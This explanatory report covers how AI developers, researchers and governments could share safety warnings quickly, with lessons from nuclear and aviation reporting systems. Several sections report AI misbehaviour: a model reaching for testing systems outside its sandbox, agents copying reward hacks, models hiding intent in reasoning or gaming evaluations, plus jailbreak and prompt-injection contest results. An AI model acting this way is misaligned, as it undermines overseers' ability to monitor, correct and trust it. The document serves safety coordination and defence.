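# Rapid information sharing on AI safety between developers, researchers and governments

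## What is a trusted information-sharing network, and why build it before a crisis?

A trusted information-sharing network is a standing arrangement for organisations to warn one another about a danger they share. Companies in finance, energy and healthcare have run such networks for years. In AI safety, the members would be frontier developers (companies that train some of the most capable models of the day), independent researchers and government officials. Their warnings might concern a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, or a test result showing that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. This knowledge usually starts inside one organisation, but the people who could use it work elsewhere.

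### A warning that did not travel

The nuclear industry has a well-documented example of the problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure in the reactor fell while the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates that pressure. The operators apparently trusted the rising level and interfered with the emergency pumps that keep the core under water. Nothing serious followed, because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and the operators shut a second valve after about 20 minutes.

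Several engineers saw what could have happened. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes a memorandum in which a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions. At full power, he wrote, damage to the fuel was "quite possible, perhaps probable". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, pointed out the same likely mistake in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, independently analysed the problem, and his analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither told the companies that ran the plants about the problem.

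On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after the memorandum, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They too believed there was too much water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and the core was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone. It judged that the radiation had a negligible effect on physical health, and estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant.

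The Commission called the underlying fault a lack of "closure". People raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure the lessons reached those who needed them. Thirteen months was enough time to write to a handful of control rooms. Three Mile Island was also poorly placed to receive such a letter, because reports of trouble at other plants sometimes took months to reach the right person there. The industry began to fix this weakness after the accident.

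### The four parts of a network

A network that could have carried the Davis-Besse warning has four parts: people who know each other, channels where they can be sure who is speaking, rules on what members may share and how recipients may use it, and someone at the receiving end who can act.

Existing relationships matter because early warnings are usually only partly confirmed. An engineer who calls a counterpart at a rival company with a suspicion has to trust that person not to leak it or use it as a sales pitch. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety and security information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes such exchange as heavily dependent on trust. The exchange quickly becomes less useful once participants fear a regulator's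 penalty, a lawsuit or a lost commercial advantage.

The channel has to be authenticated so that recipients can verify who sent a message. A forged alert could be an attack, for instance if it panicked a company into shutting down a service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) adds that whoever runs the channel should guard it as a high-value asset, since an intruder would find every member's weaknesses in one place.

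With shared rules, members don't have to negotiate each message separately. The FMF's members set theirs in a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which covers a few serious kinds of risk and allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security.

The last part failed in 1978, when two organisations had the warning and neither treated passing it on as its job. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same failure in general terms, saying that information does not reach the people who need it when nobody has the task of receiving it or acting on it. In AI, the person with this task needs real authority. Someone who receives a warning at night may need to switch off an application or halt the fine-tuning of a model, and Gekker and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may take such steps.

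### Sharing, reporting and response

The FMF distinguishes "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" along four dimensions, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It warns that a mechanism built for one will serve the others badly.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After a defined event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
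| Direction | Among all members | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In a hypothetical example of information sharing, testers at an AI developer find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and use it to make the model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Nobody outside the company has used it yet. The developer tells its counterparts at other companies, who try the jailbreak on their own models. Two of those models also fail, and one company sends back a filter that catches most versions of the jailbreak.

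Three weeks later, a customer gets usable instructions out of the model with a variant that the filter misses. If the event meets the definition in a law that binds the company, the company must send a formal notice by a deadline to the authority the law names, which is called incident reporting. It may hear nothing back. Meanwhile, engineers carry out incident response by blocking the customer's account, repairing the filter and searching the logs for anyone else who tried the same thing.

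The distinction between sharing and reporting matters most for near misses, events that caused no serious harm but could have. Many will fall below any sensible legal threshold for reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that voluntary channels suit them better. The FMF's members have an interest in narrow reporting duties because they are the companies that would have to file the reports, but Davis-Besse still supports the argument. The regulator investigated the stuck valve, but the operators who needed the lesson did not get it, so a stricter duty to report would have changed nothing unless someone had also passed the lesson on.

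Joining the two mechanisms carelessly can damage both. If sharing information in a forum triggers a duty to report, companies will share less. The FMF keeps the two separate, and told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Reports also do little good if the recipient cannot act on them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, observe that the new reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York all assume an authority that can trace, contain and repair what companies report, and that nobody has specified what that authority should do.

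### Who can see what

Each group in the network has information that the others lack. Private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. A developer can read its own logs, test its unreleased models and watch attackers probe its accounts. It cannot see any of this at a rival, so an attack that one company has already faced can still surprise another. Gekker and colleagues report that when one organisation finds a failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again.

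Government testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), work with several companies under agreements that give them access other institutions lack. Their staff can therefore notice when two competing models share a weakness. Security agencies have intelligence on attackers, including foreign states, and see a greater number and variety of attacks than most researchers do, though much of what they know is classified. Outside researchers lack company logs and classified intelligence, but they can give the same prompts to several companies' public products and compare the answers. They also have no product of their own to protect.

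In the jailbreak example, no single member could gather all the relevant information. The developer would know which account obtained the instructions. An institute might know that the jailbreak also works on a rival's unreleased model, an agency might recognise the person behind the account, and a researcher might find that the jailbreak works on a freely downloadable model too.

Existing plans cover only part of this group. *AI Integrity (2026)*, which deals with hidden backdoors in AI models, calls for an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) to collect threat information and share it among frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. The US government's earlier AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC for the infrastructure sectors that use AI, but not for the companies that develop it.

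### The case for building early

Building these parts can take longer than a warning stays useful. The six companies in the FMF already belonged to one organisation when they signed their agreement in March 2025, but they still needed legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. In May 2026, the exchange was still confined to those six companies. Security clearances are also slow, because investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and past jobs, and sometimes require a polygraph test. Without cleared staff, a company cannot receive classified intelligence about who is attacking it.

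Findings go out of date while this goes on. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months, as models and the ways people deploy them change. Some details go out of date sooner. A network address that identifies an attacker helps other companies only until the attacker moves to a new one, which can happen within days. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI failure could spread across connected networks in minutes, whereas an industrial accident takes hours or days. If this forecast is right, even a fast phone call would come too late, and only steps that the parties had agreed beforehand would help.

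Three Mile Island is another example of improvised communication. The President's Commission found "almost total confusion" in the emergency response, with people making key recommendations based on inaccurate information. Nearby communities had almost no detailed emergency plans and did their most relevant planning during the accident. On the third day, some NRC officials misread a burst of radiation and recommended immediate evacuation. Over the following weekend, others wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor was about to explode. These false alarms contributed to severe, short-lived mental stress, which the Commission judged to be the accident's main health effect.

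Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects something similar in an AI crisis. Developers' safety policies specify when each company will tighten its own safeguards but include little about how companies and governments would act together, so the crucial conversations would first happen during the emergency. He draws on experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. When they do not know where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the rest will pay. He proposes that companies and agencies file their intended responses to a set of scenarios in advance, so that the others can examine them.

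The historical evidence for building a network before a crisis is more mixed than advocates suggest. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, and concluded that a crisis leads to better governance when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. Mengesha and colleagues read the same three cases as showing that the response networks took shape during the crises. Both readings can be true, so waiting does not always end in failure. Advocates of building early therefore have to argue that an AI crisis would leave less room to learn while responding. That argument rests more on how fast and severe such a crisis is expected to be than on any crisis so far.

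### The risk of preparing for the wrong thing

A network built early may be designed for a threat that never comes. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but planners failed to anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

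The nuclear industry had made the same mistake. Before 1979, regulators and designers concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe and assumed that smaller accidents needed no separate attention. A 1974 government study had shown that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely and could end just as badly, but the NRC made no systematic use of it. An AI network founded on today's worries about jailbreaks and stolen models could overlook other risks in the same way.

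A network's list of reportable threats can be obsolete in a year, but knowing whom to call at a rival company, and the authority of the person who answers, should still be useful when the threats change. A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues offers some support for this. They rated government capabilities against a range of AI crisis scenarios. Coordination, meaning the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing an AI system already in use, so coordination seems to help in many crises but seldom to end them. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking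 as tentative. It still advises governments to check their working relationships with AI companies before a crisis, because doing so takes few resources.

Neglect is harder to guard against. Mengesha warns that monitoring systems without steady funding and skilled staff decay into periodic check-ins that warn nobody, which makes further spending on them look even less worthwhile. Sharing near misses helps because they happen far more often than disasters. This gives members a reason to keep using the channel and a chance to discover before a crisis that a contact has changed jobs.

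## Which findings would rival AI developers need to share, and how quickly?

A developer needs to hear about a rival's problem if the developer probably has the same problem and can do something about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides the information its members exchange into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. These categories are too broad to determine how quickly a finding should be shared. News of a stolen password may be useless after a week, while a flawed training method can matter for as long as anyone uses it.

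### Attacks and attackers

Safeguard bypasses, such as jailbreaks, are the most familiar kind of finding to share. Testers at UK AISI found a way past every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The time they needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. As bypasses take longer to find, a company is less likely to find all of them itself. A developer that is told about a bypass can add a filter or retrain its model. The exact wording of a bypass is dangerous because anyone can reuse it, but it reveals little about how the sender built its model.

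Information about hostile actors becomes outdated faster. Someone who loses an account at one company can open another at a rival the same day, and only the rival can close it. The same applies to stolen access keys and to groups of accounts that collect a model's answers for unauthorized distillation, which means training another model on those answers. Some intruders apply for jobs instead. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who obtained IT positions at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A useful warning contains names, payment details or network addresses, so a mistake can harm an innocent customer or applicant.

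A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top freely downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. It also says that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few, and that it may be impossible to verify that every copy is gone. The first hours matter most because the victim and its cloud provider may still be able to stop the transfer. Rivals need to know how the thief got in, because they may use the same supplier or employ someone with the same contacts.

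### Problems inside the models

When a model crosses a threshold for a capability of concern, rivals' next models may do so too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that a developer can update its own safety levels in response to such news. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists what the company might tell governments: the model's relevant characteristics, the test results and the plans for reducing the risk. The framework says only that the company "may" consider telling other organisations, and the evaluation gave this part 50 percent because of such vague wording. Developers have a commercial reason to be cautious about sharing this news, since it reveals what an unreleased model can do.

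Misbehaviour includes deceiving users, hiding an ability during a test and leaving a test environment. UK AISI describes a model given a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, so this was also a near miss. Anyone who runs similar tests could look for the same opening within days. Other near misses become useful only when several organisations pool them and see a pattern, which can take months. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to work out how AI reporting systems should handle near misses.

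Developers also use similar training methods, public datasets and open-source software, so several can have the same flaw without knowing it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded their models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, during training. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intent. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that if training directly rewards or penalises the reasoning, models can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic's scoring system had access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of one model's training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models. The post praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built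 an automatic detector, scanned its past training and found that it had made the same mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

A monitoring or testing method can also stop working for everyone who relies on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include staff at competing developers, recommends investing in reading models' reasoning but warns that the method may be fragile. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, its memory, and training that encourages honesty. With so few sources, developers need to know promptly when one becomes unreliable.

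### A timetable for first warnings

The time bands below are a judgement based on how soon recipients could act and how soon the information would lose its value. They do not come from a law or an existing agreement.

| Finding | Who else is exposed | Who can act | First warning within | Danger of the details | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard bypass | Developers whose models fail the same way | Safeguard teams | **Days**, or hours if attackers already use it; value falls as companies repair their models | High | Low |
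| Hostile actor or stolen access | The next company the actor tries | Account security and hiring teams | **Hours**; attackers soon change accounts | Low for the public, but includes personal data | Medium |
| Theft or leak of weights | Companies with the same supplier or intruder; the public | Security teams, cloud providers, governments | **Hours**; copies spread quickly | High | High |
| New capability of concern | Developers close behind; the public | Testing teams, governments | **Weeks** before release, days after it; value lasts until rivals reach the same level | High | High |
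| Deception, escape from a test or hidden ability | Developers with similar models or tests | Training and testing teams | **Days**; value lasts until the next models replace these | Medium | Medium |
| Flaw in shared methods, data or software | Everyone who uses them | Training and engineering teams | **Weeks** for a training flaw, hours for software under attack | Low to high | Medium |
| Failed monitoring or testing method | Everyone who relies on it | Testing teams, government institutes | **Days**; each new release may depend on a misleading result | Usually low | Low |
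| Near miss | Organisations with similar procedures | Safety teams | **Months**, or days if others can check for the cause; lessons last | Usually low | Medium |

Failed tests seem the easiest findings for rivals to start sharing, because the news is urgent but reveals little. Sharing news of stolen model weights is much harder, since the developer has only hours to decide whether to disclose a theft it would rather keep quiet.

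### How well attacks transfer between models

Sharing bypasses is useful mainly if different companies' models fail in similar ways. The best evidence that they do comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and files the agents read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 8,600 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, and all 13 models were vulnerable.

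The team then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against 15 models. Only 44 of these attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, had a success rate of 0 percent on Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The models are also about a year old. Still, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported high transfer in an earlier contest too, and warned that different AI systems could fail together.

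This makes the exchange uneven, because the company with the strongest safeguards has the most useful bypasses to share and gets little back from weaker rivals. The contest did not solve this, since each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. A rival would apparently not have received the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, even though many of them also worked on the rival's model.

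Attacks that researchers develop on small open models give more mixed results. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on one Qwen model and replayed them unchanged on other models. The average success rate ranged from 20.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 43.9 percent on a small Gemma model from Google. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used altered images, found almost no transfer to large commercial models. Harmful requests succeeded 24 percent of the time against GPT-5 without any attack and 26 percent with it. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack lowered the rate from 30 to 20 percent. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) partly explains these results. It found that transfer depends on how strong the attack is and how similarly the two models represent text internally. A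 developer therefore can't assume that a bypass affects its rivals' models, but the rivals can test it.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Teams of AI agents can pick up bad behaviour without any attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by cheating. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, using five OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Agents received programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

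When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

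The effect appeared in every OpenAI model and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, in another experiment, which Vaid cites, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A warning about one company's models could therefore mislead other developers. A more useful warning would describe the conditions, here a faulty automatic check and a record that other agents can read, so that each developer can test its own agents.

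The study has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and a single OpenAI model accounted for about 16,000 of the agents. The cheating spread within a shared workspace, not from one company to another. Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread among Google DeepMind agents through a library of accepted proofs. After a separate incident with OpenAI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautioned that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

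Vaid found that a warning from an honest agent held cheating to 20 percent when the record did not mark a cheat as accepted, but 82 percent of agents cheated despite the same warning when it did. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96 to 68 percent. News of a faulty check is therefore much more useful to a company that runs teams of agents if it arrives before the agents start building on work that the check has accepted.

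### The minimum useful message

Suppose several developers use the same public test to look for hidden misbehaviour. One of them checks whether the test still works by training a model to sabotage code when there is no sign of monitoring, and the model passes.

Rivals have good reason to worry about the same failure. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a deceptive model able to recognise a test may behave well during it and differently after release. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being in a test has already influenced alignment results, and cites both an Anthropic model and one of its own. A first warning could be as short as this:

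> Version 3 of the test gave a clean score in 46 of 50 runs to a model we had trained to sabotage code. We have not tried other models and do not know the cause. For now, we advise against approving a release based on this test alone. You can check your own setup by running the test on a model you know misbehaves. This notice is for safety work only and is not to be forwarded. The duty contact will take replies, and we will send the next update on Thursday.

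The sender can leave out the size of its model, the training data, the release date, the full transcripts and the method used to create the saboteur. It can also send the message before it knows whether the test failed because the model recognised it or tampered with it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to test them, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity for sabotage.

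The most valuable part of a disclosure is how recipients can check their own setup. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's training mistake, it could not fully judge the damage because OpenAI kept the amount of training secret for commercial reasons. A rival doesn't need that figure to look for the same mistake in its own training. It can change only the written reasoning in a sample of training records and see whether the score changes, a method Redwood Research had already suggested in its post about Anthropic.

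Common tests make such messages easier to write. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code and most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how well monitors can read its models' reasoning. A developer that finds a fault in one of these tests can name the dataset, and others can rerun it. Some material is too dangerous to publish, and the Frontier Model Forum says in its *Progress Update* that it wants to distribute such tools privately. Other findings need more detail from the start. A safeguard team can do little about a bypass without an example, and nobody can close a hostile account without identifying details.

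### Ambiguous findings and false alarms

Most early findings are ambiguous, and sharing all of them could make a network useless. The Frontier Model Forum warns that too much sharing burdens members with "low-value noise", meaning information without context or clear relevance. It also warns that incident reports will be premature and unreliable if their deadlines are set as though the analysis were already finished.

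In the transfer experiments, 26 percent of harmful requests to GPT-5 succeeded with the altered images, compared with 24 percent with no attack. A team that saw only the first figure might have alerted the whole industry when there was little to report. Dziemian and colleagues also found that many successful attacks failed when they reran them on the same model, so a recipient who tries a bypass once could dismiss a real warning. A message that gives the number of attempts and how often harmful requests succeed without the attack would prevent some mistakes of both kinds.

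Waiting for certainty would not work either, because some findings may never become certain. After reading OpenAI's investigation of its training mistake, the reviewer at Redwood Research said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern about releasing the affected models, but still saw perhaps a 3 percent chance that the models had learned not to mention misaligned goals or other worrying things in their reasoning. Other developers could still act on the finding by checking their own training. Early sharing also improved the report, because OpenAI sent Redwood Research a draft and then added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

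Gekker and colleagues want networks to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. This is compatible with the Forum's concern about noise if senders request only the action their evidence justifies. A weak signal is enough to request that a test be rerun, because that takes little effort. Delaying a release is far more disruptive and should usually wait until a second team has reproduced the result. This approach works least well for stolen access and stolen weights, where a disruptive step may be needed within hours, so companies that want those warnings in time will have to accept that some of them are wrong.

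## Why would competitors tell each other about their failures?

A company that warns its rivals about a fault takes on the work and risk, while the rivals get most of the benefit. Lawyers have to check the warning, and someone harmed by the fault might later use the warning in court. A regulator could open an inquiry, a journalist could get hold of a copy, and competitors learn where the sender's model is weak. Some companies also fear breaking antitrust law. Each company would therefore rather receive warnings than send them, which economists call free-riding. If they all act on that preference, no warnings are sent.

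### A worked example

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each find a jailbreak that also works on the other's model. A warning saves the recipient $5 million in damage and costs the sender $2 million in legal work, embarrassment and lost advantage. These figures are illustrative. The table shows each company's gain in millions of dollars.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
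| **A stays silent** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

If B shares, A gains 5 by staying silent and only 3 by sharing. If B stays silent, A loses 2 by sharing and nothing by staying silent. Silence is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both stay silent and get nothing, when they could have had 3 each by sharing.

This can change when companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each company stops sharing for good once it catches the other withholding. A company that withholds earns 5 once, while one that shares earns 3 in every round. If δ is the chance of another round, sharing is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 when δ is 40 percent or more.

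That result assumes that each company always notices when the other withholds, but a company that never mentions a jailbreak gives little sign that it found one. If the chance of another round is 50 percent, sharing is in a company's interest only if it expects its partner to notice withholding at least two-thirds of the time.

Other changes affect the cost of sending a warning:

| Situation | Net cost of sending | Worth sharing in a single exchange? | Chance of another round needed |
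|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | No | 40% |
| Legal protection removes 1.5 of the cost | 0.5 | No | 10% |
| An accident at the rival also costs the sender 3 | −1 | Yes | None |
| An accident at the rival brings the sender 1 in new business | 3 | No | 60% |

Legal protection makes cooperation easier to sustain, but a company still needs a reason to speak, and the risk of shared damage gives it one. If an accident at company B would turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry, company A should warn B even if B never returns the favour.

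### Two economic models

Free-riding can arise even when sharing a warning does the sender no direct harm. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect a set of data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and shares a fraction θ₁ of what it learns, and firm 2 does the same with x₂ and θ₂. Firm 1 tries to minimise its expected loss from a breach plus its security spending, P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁, where P is the probability of a breach and L₁ is the loss if one happens. The model does not include lawsuits, leaks or lost customers as consequences of sharing.

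In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone. If both share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only $6.67 million for the same protection. If firm 1 then stops sharing, firm 2 has to spend $10 million again. Firm 1 still receives half of what firm 2 learns, so it can cut its own spending from $6.67 million to $5 million. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms can choose how much to share, both end up sharing nothing.

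Enforced sharing lowers each firm's total costs in the model, but it doesn't always improve security. In one example, a firm cuts its own security spending so much that the chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose. The calculation leaves out harm to others, which is a serious omission for AI because the victims of a misused model may have no connection with its developer. A sharing network that led developers to do less testing of their own could save them money but leave the public less safe.

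Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then want to prevent its partner's breaches as well as its own. However, the organisation running the scheme would need to know every member's losses and how spending affects its risk. Gordon and colleagues also assume that a breach at one firm never changes the other's profits. If a firm gained from its rival's breach, it would have another reason to stay silent.

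*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that compete for customers. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks a leak that drives customers away. But sharing also makes customers trust the rival's product more, so the rival can raise its price, and the first firm can then raise its own. In this model, firms share some information but never all of it. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because they have more to gain from avoiding a price war. They also share more when one firm commits to sharing before the other decides.

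This more hopeful result assumes that one firm's sharing increases demand for the other's product. If it reduces that demand, neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share also weakens if shared knowledge lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, since the rival can then cut its prices. Neither paper tests its model on real firms, and neither model includes a race to release a better product, which is a large part of how AI developers compete.

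### How nuclear operators came to police one another

American nuclear operators had a strong reason to cooperate after Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the nuclear industry for lessons, cites Rees's history of the change, *Hostages of Each Other*. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the operators realised that one careless company could turn the public and the government against them all. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that federal liability law also tied them together financially by making plant owners the effective insurers of each other.

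In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When the oil spill commission examined it, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

At a closed meeting each year, INPO's president told the chief executives every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and charged better-rated plants less. The insurer required plants to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option.

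This confidentiality had limits, because INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors found widespread safety problems, including employees asleep at work. The NRC ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs.

The nuclear industry's record improved. INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Shutdowns and exposure are better measures of safety than output, but none of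 these figures separates INPO's effect from that of stricter regulation or better equipment. The commission concluded only that INPO appeared to have helped. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had criticised some inspections as too lenient and had asked whether industry funding compromised INPO's impartiality.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation changed the incentives for individuals. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. As at Davis-Besse, others were not warned. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to other airlines, according to *50 Years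 of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

In May 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a programme that offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported incidents. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union objected to reports going to the regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting them in April 1976. The new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. The change of recipient probably explains much of the increase, but an FAA official had also pushed for stronger immunity.

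A pilot who accidentally breaks a regulation and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, even if the FAA finds that a violation occurred. The *ASRS Program Briefing*, from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, lists the main exceptions, which include crimes, accidents and cases where the pilot had another violation in the previous five years. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from the report, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report.

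Unlike the legal protection in the worked example, this immunity gives a pilot who has broken a rule an incentive to report. But it can't be the only reason people use the system, since AOPA says that about 42 percent of reports don't involve infractions.

Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. These numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure safety, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. There is better evidence that the reports lead to action. Authorities were acting on 70 of the first 130 alerts, and reports helped shape a 1981 rule that restricts cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight.

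NASA can't force anyone to fix a hazard, though. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA had failed to act on data and repeated warnings about the growing risk of a collision there, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

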